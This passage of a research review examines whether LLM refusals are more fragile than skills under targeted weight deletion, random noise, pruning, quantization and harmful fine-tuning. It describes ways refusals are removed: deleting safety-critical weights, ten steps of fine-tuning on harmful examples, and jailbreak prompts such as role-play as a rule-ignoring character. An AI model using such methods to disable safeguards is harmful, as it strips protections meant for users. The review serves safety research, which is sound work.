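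The damaged models could also still recognize harm, but less accurately. Llama misclassified harmless requests as harmful 32% of the time, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the damage impaired the production of harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place, because a model can still explain the danger in a request it can no longer fulfill. Brief retraining on harmful examples restores much of the ability, which is consistent with that conclusion.

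### Factual knowledge didn't separate

Orgad and colleagues ran a control to check whether this method can isolate anything it targets. They used it to look for the weights behind factual knowledge, scoring weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. They then deleted sets of many sizes and measured both factual accuracy and harmful answers under prefilling. Targeting harmful answers had reduced harmfulness steeply before trivia accuracy fell much, but when they targeted facts, accuracy and harmfulness declined together, roughly in a straight line. This happened in all three models they tested.

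This is the closest thing to a matched test of a skill and a safety-related behavior, because both were tested with the same models, score and procedure. It suggests that factual recall is harder to isolate than the ability to give harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the method doesn't isolate every ability, not that harmfulness is the only one it can isolate.

However, the control is less decisive than it looks. The only other ability it measures is giving harmful answers, which need facts to be useful. A model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry will score lower on harmfulness because its instructions are vague or wrong, even if its grammar, arithmetic and refusals are unchanged. The preservation set may also have interfered with the search. Ordinary instructions include factual questions, so the subtraction would protect some of the weights the search was meant to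 find. The trivia also covers every subject, and a single body of knowledge might be a fairer counterpart to harmful answers.

There is a little evidence that narrower knowledge can be separated from a model's other abilities. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing neurons associated with a culture in Llama-3.1-8B hurt the model's predictions most on text about that culture. Neurons tied to the culture but not to its language accounted for about 76% of the effect. The experiment measured perplexity, so it doesn't show whether the model forgot any particular fact.

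### Separability grows during alignment training

Orgad and colleagues also asked where the separability of harmful answers comes from. They studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. At each stage, they looked for the largest reduction in harmful answers they could make without lowering trivia accuracy by more than five percentage points.

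| Stage just completed | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusals disabled too |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Long-context training | 70% | – |
| Tuning on example responses | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Much of the steady rise in the middle column reflects refusals. After tuning on example responses, deleting the weights mostly made the model refuse more, and with refusals disabled, the reduction was only 39%. After preference training, it was 83%. The apparent drop at the last stage disappears with a budget of ten points, where the last two stages reach 94% and 96%.

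Other models show a similar pattern. Under prefilling, the reduction was 48% in the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and 92% in the instruction-tuned version. With refusals disabled, the reduction was only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers tuned it to follow instructions without dedicated safety training. The reduction was over 93% in the pretrained Qwen2.5 models under prefilling, but these models already refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests, so their pretraining data probably contained examples of refusal.

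Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training makes harmful answers depend on a smaller set of weights that is easier to separate. OLMo-3's training stages differ in more than their safety content, so only a controlled training run could show that alignment is the cause. If they are right, the clean removal of harmful answers is partly a result of training rather than a fixed property of how models store behaviors.

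A model doesn't seem to need instruction tuning for its arithmetic to be separable. Christ and colleagues included one model without it, Microsoft's Phi-1.5, and its arithmetic separated about as well as that of the tuned models.

### Counting weights and counting damage

The next table lists these sets in order of size. The last column gives the above-chance accuracy that remained on tests of other abilities, except in the super weight's row, where it covers all tests.

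| What the deletion removes | Model | Weights deleted | Loss of the target | Ability left elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (super weight, Yu and colleagues) | Llama-7B | 1 | 84% | 16%, seven tests |
| Harmful answers (Orgad and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | about 40,000 to 80,000 | 93% | 80%, six tests |
| Refusals (Orgad and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | at most 320,000 | 93% | 96%, six tests |
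| Arithmetic (Shomali and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | at most 6 million | 95% | 94%, RACE |
| Arithmetic (Christ and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | 19 to 23 million | nearly all | similar to random deletion |
| Arithmetic (Shomali and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | at most 80 million | 98% | 89%, RACE |
| Refusals (Wei and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B chat | 156 million (3% would be about 200 million) | 92% | 66%, six tests |

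The super weight ranks far ahead of all others on concentration and last on separability, because everything else in the model relies on it. Removing that one weight is enough to ruin Llama-7B's arithmetic. A search for separable weights has to exclude weights like this and use ones that matter less, so it needs more of them. Ruining arithmetic and little else therefore takes the sets of millions shown in the table, and the same goes for refusals.

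Concentration can also be measured by how many layers the weights span. Orgad and colleagues tested whether they could remove a behavior by deleting only the selected weights within a run of consecutive layers. For refusals, using Wei and colleagues' larger sets, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the model. For harmful answers, no run covering a quarter of the layers was enough in Llama-3.1-8B, and no run covering half was enough in either of the two Qwen models. The harmful-answer weights were therefore more spread out across layers, although there were fewer of them.

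The sizes also depend heavily on how thorough the search was. Orgad and colleagues ran both methods for removing refusals, and theirs needed about 2,600 times fewer weights than Wei and colleagues' for a similar effect. The main change was to keep the sign of the score and search among harmful answers instead of refusals. They report that the two sets overlap by only 0.02% in Llama-3.1-8B. If they calculated this as they do elsewhere, dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one, then about half of the smaller set would lie inside the larger one, because sets of such different sizes couldn't overlap by more than 0.04%.

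Nobody seems to have run a signed search for arithmetic. The published sets of arithmetic weights come from an unsigned score that ignores gradients and from a short list of cutoffs, so a better search might shrink them as much as one shrank the refusal set. Until someone tries, the gap between thousands of weights for refusals and millions for arithmetic is weak evidence that refusals are more concentrated. The figures for collateral damage are only slightly easier to compare, because each research group chose different abilities to protect and different ones to test.

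A more closely matched comparison would use the same signed search on the same chat model to remove refusals, arithmetic and translation in turn. Each search would protect the other two abilities, and all three would be graded on text the model writes. The evidence so far suggests that arithmetic can be removed about as cleanly as refusals, but broad factual knowledge can't.

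## What do equal noise and compression do to skills and refusals?

Deleting carefully chosen weights can make a behavior look fragile just because someone searched for a way to break it. Random noise and compression avoid this problem because neither targets a particular behavior. Researchers can damage a single copy of a model and test it for both skills and refusals. Both undergo the same change to the weights, so any difference in how much they degrade comes from either the behaviors or the tests.

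### Scaling the noise

As mentioned earlier, Peng and colleagues scale their noise to the length of each layer's weights. For a layer with weights θ_i and a random direction d_i:

new weights = θ_i + α × (d_i / length of d_i) × length of θ_i

Researchers scale the noise to the size of the weights because the same network can exist in versions with larger or smaller weights. Suppose a layer's output is divided by its own length. Multiplying all of the layer's weights by 10 then changes nothing, because the division cancels it. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is half the size of a typical weight of 0.02 in the first version, and only a twentieth of the size of a typical weight of 0.2 in the second. The second version would look ten times as robust, although both compute the same thing. If the noise grows with the weights, both versions give the same result.

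Chen and colleagues use noise with the same standard deviation in every layer, without rescaling it to the layer's weights, so layers with smaller weights change more relative to their size. Their comparisons between abilities in the same model are still fair, because every ability gets the same noise. But converting their noise levels into values of α requires knowing how large each layer's weights are.

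### A flat region around refusals

Peng and colleagues tested the chat versions of four open models on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. In each model, the attack success rate stayed close to its original level as α moved away from zero, then rose abruptly, almost in a single step. The flat region, called the safety basin, was wider in Llama-2 13B chat than in the 7B version, and it also appeared with a different set of harmful requests.

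To compare models, Peng and colleagues calculate a safety margin, which is 100 minus the attack success rate in percent. They average it over random values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, because the models are completely broken beyond that range. The table also gives the margin without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

| Model | Attack success, intact | Average margin, default system prompt | Average margin, no system prompt |
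|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.19% | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.38% | – | 81.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, instruction-tuned | 1.15% | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 | 73.6 |

All four intact models refuse more than 97% of the requests, so their ordinary refusal rates are poor predictors of how well their refusals withstand noise. Some of the robustness also comes from the system prompt rather than the weights. In an earlier version of Mistral-7B, removing the system prompt cut the average margin from 74.1 to 20.8. These averages only roughly measure a basin's width, because the formula leaves out any noisy model that answers every request.

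Peng and colleagues tested capabilities on a much smaller scale. They moved the weights of Llama-2 7B chat along one random direction and measured its accuracy on three of the 57 subjects in MMLU: abstract algebra, high school US history and US foreign policy. The scores changed gradually, without a flat region or a sudden drop, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety. On this evidence, refusals are steadier than skills when the noise is small, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety were generally more fragile.

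The evidence is thin, though. According to the abstract, capability is highest in the intact model and declines from there, but two of the three subjects don't follow that pattern. Accuracy in foreign policy was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than in the intact model, and accuracy in abstract algebra had a peak at α = 0.2. Each of these tests has only 100 questions, and random noise is unlikely to improve a model's algebra. More likely, the model was nearly undecided on many questions, so small changes to the weights flipped some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

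The direction of the noise can affect which behavior fails first, as responses from Llama-2 7B chat published by Peng and colleagues suggest. They gave the model a simple arithmetic problem about a startup's spending and a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = −0.25, it solved the problem and complied with the request. At α = 0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused the request in nearly its usual words but couldn't solve the problem, responding that it lacked information. These are single responses, so they show only that both orders are possible.

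### Skills have flat regions too

Chen and colleagues tested more abilities and reached a different conclusion. They added noise to the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, tested each on general knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench), and found basins for all four. The models wrote out their answers, and each answer counted as either a success or a failure.

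The relative widths of the basins depended on the model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower than both. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general knowledge basin. The same kind of noise would therefore disable coding before refusals in Llama and Qwen, but would disable refusals in Mistral while general knowledge was still intact.

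Qwen2.5-7B's coding scores show how quickly an ability collapses at the edge of its basin. The intact model scored 0.88, and with noise of 0.002 on each weight it scored 0.86. It kept 91% of its score at 0.003 and 51% at 0.005, then scored zero at 0.006.

How wide a basin looks also depends on how much decline the definition allows. In the same Qwen model, the refusal rate stayed at 100% only up to noise of 0.001, while the scores for arithmetic and general knowledge didn't change up to 0.0015. If the definition allows no decline, then, safety has the narrowest basin of the three, although it looks as wide as the general one in the plots. But a perfect refusal rate is easy to lose, since a single failure to refuse lowers it.

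The absolute widths are less certain than the comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. That is ten times the noise level at which their raw scores begin to change, and above the level at which the model can no longer write any working code. They may have used different units in the two places.

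Basins also widen as models get larger. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found that the smallest, with half a billion parameters, hardly had a basin. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. This held for refusals as well as skills. If the trend continues, both refusals and skills in today's much larger models should withstand more random noise than those in these experiments.

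Basin width also depends on the difficulty of the test. Chen and colleagues found wider basins for MMLU than for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, so a model with safety training can easily refuse them, and we should expect a wide basin. A fair comparison would match safety tests with skill tests of similar difficulty.

Their results for three models that accept images are consistent with this. Reading text in an image had the widest basin, while interpreting charts, answering college-level questions about images and refusing hateful requests that included an image had narrower ones. Refusals therefore resembled the harder skills rather than differing from all skills. Chen and colleagues suggest that abilities from later stages of training are more fragile than basic perception, but the later abilities were also the harder ones,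 so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and training stage.

Training can also change how wide a basin is. Chen and colleagues pretrained two small GPT-2 models, one in the usual way and the other with random noise added to its weights at every step. When tested without noise, both had a perplexity of 21 or 22 on web text. With noise of 0.035 on each weight, perplexity rose to about 1,650 in the ordinary model but only to 34 in the other. Nobody seems to have tried this for refusals. But if training can widen a basin this much, a narrow safety basin in one model could reflect how that model was trained rather than something about safety.

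### Why the scoring method can change the answer

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to scoring. They say Peng and colleagues measured capabilities by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to given answers. Likelihood scoring also made the decline look smooth in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

As noise grows, a model's score on a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood tends to fall gradually toward the level of guessing, because some questions are closer to ties than others. If the model gives the right option a probability of 31% and the next one 30%, a tiny amount of noise can reverse their order, but reversing 90% and 5% takes much more.

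Written answers behave differently because they need many correct steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an arithmetic solution takes 200 tokens, and that noise gives each token the same small chance of an error that ruins the answer. The share of correct solutions is then:

share correct = (1 − chance of error per token)^200

With a 0.01% chance of error per token, 98% of the solutions stay correct, compared with 82% at 0.1% and 13% at 1%. At 5%, almost none do, though a single multiple-choice answer would still be correct 95% of the time. So as the error rate rises smoothly, scores on the written test barely change at first and then collapse.

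A refusal needs fewer correct steps than a long calculation. If the first ten tokens determine whether a model refuses, then at an error rate of 1% per token, it still refuses about 90% of the time, while its accuracy on the arithmetic falls to 13%. These numbers are illustrative, because real models can sometimes recover from a bad token and errors aren't independent. But they suggest that refusals can survive more random noise than coding and long calculations partly because refusals are short and start in a standard way.

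Scoring may not explain the whole disagreement, because Chen and colleagues tested different models from the earlier experiment and scaled their noise differently. MMLU accuracy also isn't a pure measure of likelihood, since each answer still counts as right or wrong. The cleanest test would score the same noisy copies of Llama-2 7B chat both ways, on all of MMLU.

### When refusals vary more than skills

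In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added random noise to each weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured refusals and four kinds of capability. At a noise level of 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It kept only 45.1% of its score on GSM8K. This noise level can't be on the same scale as Chen and colleagues', whose models collapsed at much lower values. It is probably relative to the spread of the weights in each matrix.

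The gap between instruction following and arithmetic is large enough to make any general statement about "capability" doubtful. Whether refusals look more fragile than skills depends partly on which of the two they are compared with. The gap also fits the explanation based on length, because a GSM8K answer needs a chain of correct steps, while a damaged model can stay within a word limit and still write a poor answer.

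Refusals varied far more than capabilities did between random draws of the noise. Badkur and Dak report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 67.6% for refusals and under 13% for every capability. Two noisy copies of the same model could therefore have similar skills and very different refusal rates.

A steep edge to the safety basin would produce this result. At a noise level close to the edge, half of the noisy copies might still refuse 95% of harmful requests while the other half refuse 15%. The mean refusal rate would then be 55%, with a standard deviation of 40 points and a coefficient of variation of 73%. A skill that declines gradually would have a similar score in every copy. High variation is therefore compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that refusals are very stable at lower noise levels.

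The coefficient can also mislead because it grows as the mean shrinks, even if the spread stays the same. A refusal rate that averages 10% and varies by 7 points has a coefficient of 70%, while an arithmetic score that averages 70% and varies by the same 7 points has a coefficient of 10%. Readers therefore need the average refusal rate to judge whether the refusal result is evidence of fragility.

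Badkur and Dak also compared the two ways of scoring on the same damaged model, so their study is the most direct evidence on the dispute. They added very strong noise, at a level of 2.0, to the attention block in layer 29. The model kept 47.4% of its MMLU performance when they scored it by likelihood, but 4.4% when it had to write its answers. In 93.1% of cases, they couldn't extract an answer from what it wrote. This comparison suggests that the scoring produced much of the pattern in an earlier part of their study, where different components had seemed to support different skills.

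The likelihood figure may overstate how much of the model's skill survived. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), the intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4% on MMLU. If the 47.4% is a share of a raw score like that one, the damaged model got about 29% of the questions right, and guessing would get 25%. It would then have kept only about 11% of its above-chance score, which would remove most of the apparent conflict with the result for written answers.

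### Did the model comply, or did it break?

With some amounts of noise added to its weights, Llama-2 7B chat still writes fluently but no longer refuses. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of noisy copies of the model on 80 ordinary prompts from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. Perplexity stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction, while the attack success rate was already high at smaller values. They needed this test because a phrase matcher that looks for refusals counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the steep edge of the safety basin could have been the point where the model stopped writing sensible text.

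This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the fluent answers were harmful. In the virus tutorial that the model wrote at α = −0.25, the advice is to begin by identifying the needs of the person or organization you are trying to help, which is grammatical but would be no use to an attacker. Peng and colleagues got a similar result with a judge model, Llama Guard 2, but that doesn't show harm either, because a judge may label a response unsafe for agreeing to help, even if the help is useless.

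Noise in a model's activations can remove refusals without making the model give harmful help. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) studies models that run their internal state through the same layers several times before answering. The researchers add noise to this process without changing the weights. They sort the answers to harmful prompts into refusals, relevant answers without a refusal, fluent but off-topic answers, and broken text. In one type of looped model, the strongest noise removed the refusals, but the answers were broken or off-topic instead of harmful. A phrase matcher would have counted these answers as successful attacks, sharply raising the reported success rate.

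In another type, which reads the prompt again on each pass, the researchers measured how similar the noisy answers were to the originals. Answers to factual questions changed least and answers to harmful prompts changed most. This is weak evidence that safety is more fragile, because a refusal can be worded in many ways, while a trivia question usually has one short answer. Chen and colleagues saw noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B refuse the same hacking request in several ways. Similarity to the original text is therefore a poor measure of safety under any kind of noise.

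The noise experiments need a measure that distinguishes fewer refusals from more harmful help. Sorting responses into four groups, as the looped-model study does, would be a simple way to do this. Without such a measure, the attack success rate is an upper limit on how dangerous a noisy model has become.

### Removing the weights that seem to matter least

Engineers prune a model, or delete some of its weights, to make it smaller or faster. They usually look for the least important weights so that the model keeps as much ability as possible. Wei and colleagues searched for safety-critical weights in Llama-2 chat and, as a baseline, also deleted weights at random. Randomly removing only 10% of the weights lowered average accuracy on their six tests to below 0.5 and noticeably reduced the model's safety.

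When Wei and colleagues instead deleted the weights with the lowest importance scores for refusals, accuracy stayed above 0.5 and the model became slightly safer under attacks that change how it picks its tokens. The results for attacks with optimized strings were erratic, possibly because they had optimized the strings for the intact model. Changing the weights can stop such a string from working without strengthening the model's refusals.

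Peng and colleagues saw the same effect with random noise. They tested prompts that earlier researchers had optimized to break Llama-2 and Vicuna, and some slightly noisy copies resisted them much better than the original models did. Only six such prompts were available for Llama-2, and only four of them worked on the intact model. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could optimize a prompt against several noisy copies at once. So if a model resists old jailbreaks after its weights are changed, that is weak evidence of a wide safety basin.

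Moderate pruning can also make models refuse more jailbreaks that weren't tuned to a particular set of weights. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the attention weights in three chat models of about seven billion parameters each. They used the Wanda score, which Christ and colleagues had used to find arithmetic weights, but deleted the weights with the lowest scores instead of the highest. They then made 2,250 requests by combining 225 harmful tasks with 10 jailbreak prompts, such as instructions to play a character who ignores all rules.

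Llama-2 7B chat and Vicuna refused more of these requests as pruning increased to 20%, while Mistral changed little. The average improvement for Llama-2 was 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30%, Llama-2 refused fewer requests than it had before pruning. The table shows how some of its skills changed, with MMLU corrected for guessing.

| Attention weights deleted | MMLU, above-chance retention | GSM8K accuracy kept | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
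|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 6.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 7.02 |
| 20% | 96% | 92% | 7.16 |
| 30% | 95% | 78% | 7.26 |

Hasan and colleagues see no significant loss of performance in these results, but arithmetic did decline. At 20%, the model refused more jailbreaks and solved slightly fewer arithmetic problems. At 30%, it was worse at both, while its general knowledge had barely changed. The comparison between safety and capability again depends on which skill is used to measure capability.

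The scoring makes the improvement in refusals more convincing. A separate model sorted the responses into refusals, correct answers, and attempts that were irrelevant, inadequate or wrong, and Hasan and colleagues counted those failed attempts as successful jailbreaks. If pruning had only made the models less coherent, their safety scores would have fallen. Incoherent text therefore can't explain the increase in refusals, though it could explain part of the decline at 30% pruning.

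Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning helps a model generalize, because the pruned Llama-2 paid less attention to the distracting parts of the jailbreak prompts. Their other tests are too small or too easy to add much evidence. When the same jailbreak prompts contained requests from AdvBench, Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 requests before pruning and 5,706 after losing 20% of its attention weights. In a test of optimized attacks on 10 requests, four attacks succeeded on the intact model, none at 30% pruning and four at 40%. They call the result at 30% statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it is the best of four comparisons and disappears at 40% pruning.

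Heavier pruning does much more damage to skills. Von Rad and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested each version on a wide range of tasks. The figures below are calculated from their scores, with MMLU corrected for guessing. The other tests, which include MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFBench (instruction following), require written answers.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFBench |
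|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights deleted, Wanda | 43% | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| Half the weights deleted, SparseGPT | 64% | 48% | 28% | 88% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, GPTQ | 100% | 93% | 66% | 89% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, AWQ | 100% | 95% | 73% | 100% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 8 bits | 93% | 95% | 80% | 96% |

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression preserves knowledge better than reasoning, but part of that difference comes from guessing. The Wanda version keeps 66% of its MMLU score and 25% of its GSM8K score. Correcting for guessing lowers the MMLU figure to 43%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On GPQA, the same version scored 23.3%, which is below chance, but without the correction it would appear to keep 70% of its ability.

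Qwen2.5-7B withstood the same treatment far better. After Wanda removed half its weights, it kept 90% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 87% of its accuracy on GSM8K. By comparison, removing a single super weight from Llama-7B destroyed most of its ability. Pruning methods like Wanda depend on most weights being dispensable and a few being vital. Wanda would give a super weight a very high score and keep it.

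### Rounding as a kind of noise

Quantization changes nearly every weight a little, which makes it more like random noise than like pruning. The rounding error on each weight lies somewhere between minus half and plus half of the grid's spacing. If it is spread evenly over that range, then:

standard deviation of the error = spacing / √12

This allows a rough comparison with the noise experiments. Suppose a block of weights has a standard deviation of 0.02 and ranges from −0.06 to 0.06. Rounding to N bits allows 2^N grid points, twice as many as the simple formula given earlier uses. If the grid uses all of them, the spacing at eight bits is 0.12 / 255, or about 0.0005. The rounding error then has a standard deviation of about 0.00014, or 0.7% of the typical weight, so α is about 0.007. At four bits, the spacing is 0.12 / 15, or 0.008, and the error is about 12% of the typical weight, so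 α is about 0.12. Random noise about twice that size, in one direction, was enough to stop Llama-2 7B chat from refusing a request.

Practical four-bit methods do better than this simple version because they use finer grids for small groups of weights and adjust the rounding to keep each layer's outputs close to the original. In the results above, four-bit rounding barely changed MMLU scores and reduced GSM8K accuracy by 5% to 7%. Changes designed to preserve outputs evidently do much less damage than random noise, so a model that still performs well after quantization doesn't necessarily have a wide basin.

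Average scores can also hide many changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of a model's answers between right and wrong while total accuracy dropped by less than 2%. If 7 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, 13 have changed but accuracy falls by only one point. The paper also cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses to tests of social bias flipped between biased and unbiased. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, which fits the idea that noise flips near-ties first.

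This cancellation makes skills look more robust than refusals in any comparison of averages. A model with 60% accuracy has many wrong answers that can become right, offsetting the right answers it loses. But when a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, almost every flip is a lost refusal. The same number of flips can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and lower the refusal rate. Counting the flips in each direction for both behaviors would be fairer than comparing averages.

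### Does a compressed model that keeps its skills also keep its safety?

Benchmarks for compressed models often report a single trustworthiness score, which can combine very different things. *LLMCBench* (2024) found that quantized models kept more than 95% on its trustworthiness measure, while the best pruning method kept about 94% and methods that delete individual weights kept under 90%. The method that did best on this measure wasn't the one that best preserved ordinary performance. But according to von Rad and colleagues, the benchmark measures trustworthiness with TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and AdversarialGLUE, which tests language understanding on altered inputs, so its score doesn't measure refusals.

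*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) used a broader set of tests, including tests of fairness, toxicity and robustness. According to the summary in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, the effects of compression differed considerably across kinds of trustworthiness. An average would have hidden these differences, just as an average over skills hides the difference between MMLU and competition mathematics.

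Von Rad and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison because they measured skills and safety on the same compressed models and expressed both as a share of the original model's score. They used seven compression methods and more than 40 datasets, and checked their automatic judges against human ratings on 200 examples. They found that a model's retained performance doesn't indicate whether it has retained its safety, fairness and privacy.

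This finding concerns how well performance predicts safety, and it doesn't mean that compression always harms safety more than skills. If some methods harm skills more and others harm safety more, performance will be a poor guide to safety even when neither is generally more fragile. Either way, the practical advice for engineers is to test safety again after compression. Comparing fragility requires knowing the direction and size of the difference, which vary with the method.

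Their safety score also combines three parts: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Changes in these parts can offset each other. If compression lowers refusals of harmful requests by 10 percentage points and raises correct answers to the harmless ones by 10 points, the average of the three doesn't change, even though the model has become more compliant with both kinds of request. Testing whether refusals are fragile therefore requires looking at the parts separately.

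Compression can still be the safer choice when the alternative is a smaller model. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compared small language models with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B whose weights had been rounded to four bits. The rounded model scored about 63% on trustworthiness, while models with roughly a third as many parameters typically scored around 50%. The models also differed in size and training, so the comparison can't show how much safety the rounding removed.

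## What happens under worst-case changes and fine-tuning?

Worst-case changes and fine-tuning each move the weights in one particular direction, whereas random noise spreads the change over billions of directions, most of which hardly affect any behavior.

### The most damaging direction

Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction in the three chat models they had tested with random noise. They start with some change to the weights, δ, and adjust it step by step to increase the model's error. After each step, they rescale δ to the typical length of the random noise:

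maximize L(θ + αδ), with ‖δ‖² = average ‖random noise‖²

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its error on a benchmark, and α sets how far the weights move. Safety, arithmetic, coding and general knowledge collapsed completely in all three models at the smallest step tested, and their four curves coincide.

This result doesn't show which of the four behaviors breaks most easily, because it shows only that each one fails somewhere below the smallest step. A search with smaller steps might find that refusals fail before arithmetic, or after it. The search also doesn't require any behavior to stay intact, so it can pick a direction that ruins the model's grammar and therefore every score.

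We should expect directions like this in a space with so many dimensions, as the toy model showed. A small change of length r raises the error by about r‖g‖ if it follows the gradient g. If the change is in a random direction, the effects of changing different weights mostly cancel, and the error typically changes by only r‖g‖ / √d, where d is the number of weights.

Deleting OLMo-1B's two super weights wrecks the model. Its largest weights are about 0.83, so the deletion moves the model a Euclidean distance of at most 1.2 in weight space. Random noise of 0.001 on each of a billion weights moves a model about 32. Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores at that noise level, although a model as small as OLMo-1B might not.

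For the same reason, a wide basin guarantees very little. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's score after any fine-tuning, averaged over copies with random noise added:

new score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − distance / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the noise on each weight, and the distance is how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, σ is 0.003 and the old score is 0.9, so the guaranteed refusal rate drops to 50% once the weights have moved 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. The noise itself moves them a distance of about 250. The bound applies equally to any skill with the same basin, so it gives no reason to expect refusals to fail first.

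Wider basins still seem to help against ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise. It had a much wider basin and lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on new data.

### Three directions of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues then compared three real fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B. For each one, they took the difference between the weights before and after training, rescaled it in the same way, and tested the model at various distances along it.

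The mildest direction led to an official later version of the model, which Alibaba had trained on data similar to the original. Moving the weights this way had much the same effect as adding random noise, and the model kept refusing harmful requests until it left the basin. The next direction came from training for one pass on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that differs more from the original training data. Here the basin was narrower and steeper.

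The last direction came from ten training steps on harmful examples from AdvBench. The model learned to begin its replies by agreeing, and its refusal rate fell sharply. Its scores on arithmetic, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as they had under random noise.

The clearest evidence that safety is easier to break than capability comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied harmful fine-tuning to one model and measured four behaviors. Only refusals broke, and the fine-tuning did fairly little harm to the other three behaviors. In the abstract, they describe harmful fine-tuning as moving along "nearly worst-case directions", but the worst-case directions they found destroyed all four behaviors.

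The evidence has two weaknesses. AdvBench supplied both the training examples and the safety test, so the test partly measures how well the model learned its training data. More importantly, the training targeted refusals, and nobody ran the opposite experiment of training the model for ten steps to fail at arithmetic and then checking whether it still refused.

*AsFT* also found that the direction of a weight change matters. It defines the "alignment direction" as the difference between a base model's weights and its chat version's. *AsFT* reports that a model can move far in that direction and stay safe, while a small move in the direction of harmful fine-tuning breaks its refusals. The researchers attribute the damage to movement at right angles to the alignment direction. But that can't be what makes harmful fine-tuning so damaging, because almost every direction in a space this large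 is nearly at right angles to any other. The average cosine similarity to the alignment direction was close to zero both for harmful fine-tuning (0.0006) and for random directions (0.0085), and Peng and colleagues had already found that models can withstand a lot of random noise.

Their defense does show that learning a new task needn't damage refusals. They trained Llama-2 7B chat on a harmless task with up to a fifth of the data replaced by harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of harmful requests on average. Adding a penalty on movement away from the alignment direction reduced this to 4.1%, with about the same accuracy on the new task.

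### What does training against a skill do?

The closest counterpart to harmful fine-tuning is machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge or a specific skill. *Reveal and Release* (2025) tried to remove a model's coding ability by training it to forget its own answers to programming problems, while also training it on school arithmetic to protect its mathematics. The model's score on MBPP+, a strict coding test, fell to zero, but it could still do the arithmetic.

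Training can therefore remove a skill selectively, at least when the training data preserves the other skill being tested. The published scores cover only coding and arithmetic, so the model may have lost other abilities, including the ability to refuse requests. Another method, preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others, slightly improved the model's coding instead of removing it.

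Unlearning can also damage knowledge that a model is meant to keep, unless that knowledge is well protected. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Their simplest method reverses ordinary training, raising the model's error on the target text. In the mildest run, accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 65.4%, while accuracy on text the model was supposed to remember fell from 65.5% to 54.0%. Each is a relative loss of about 17%. A gentler method did less damage to the remembered text, but accuracy on the target text fell only to 76.2%.

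*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar damage in models that accept images. Every unlearning method that changed the weights also weakened general reasoning, which none of them had targeted.

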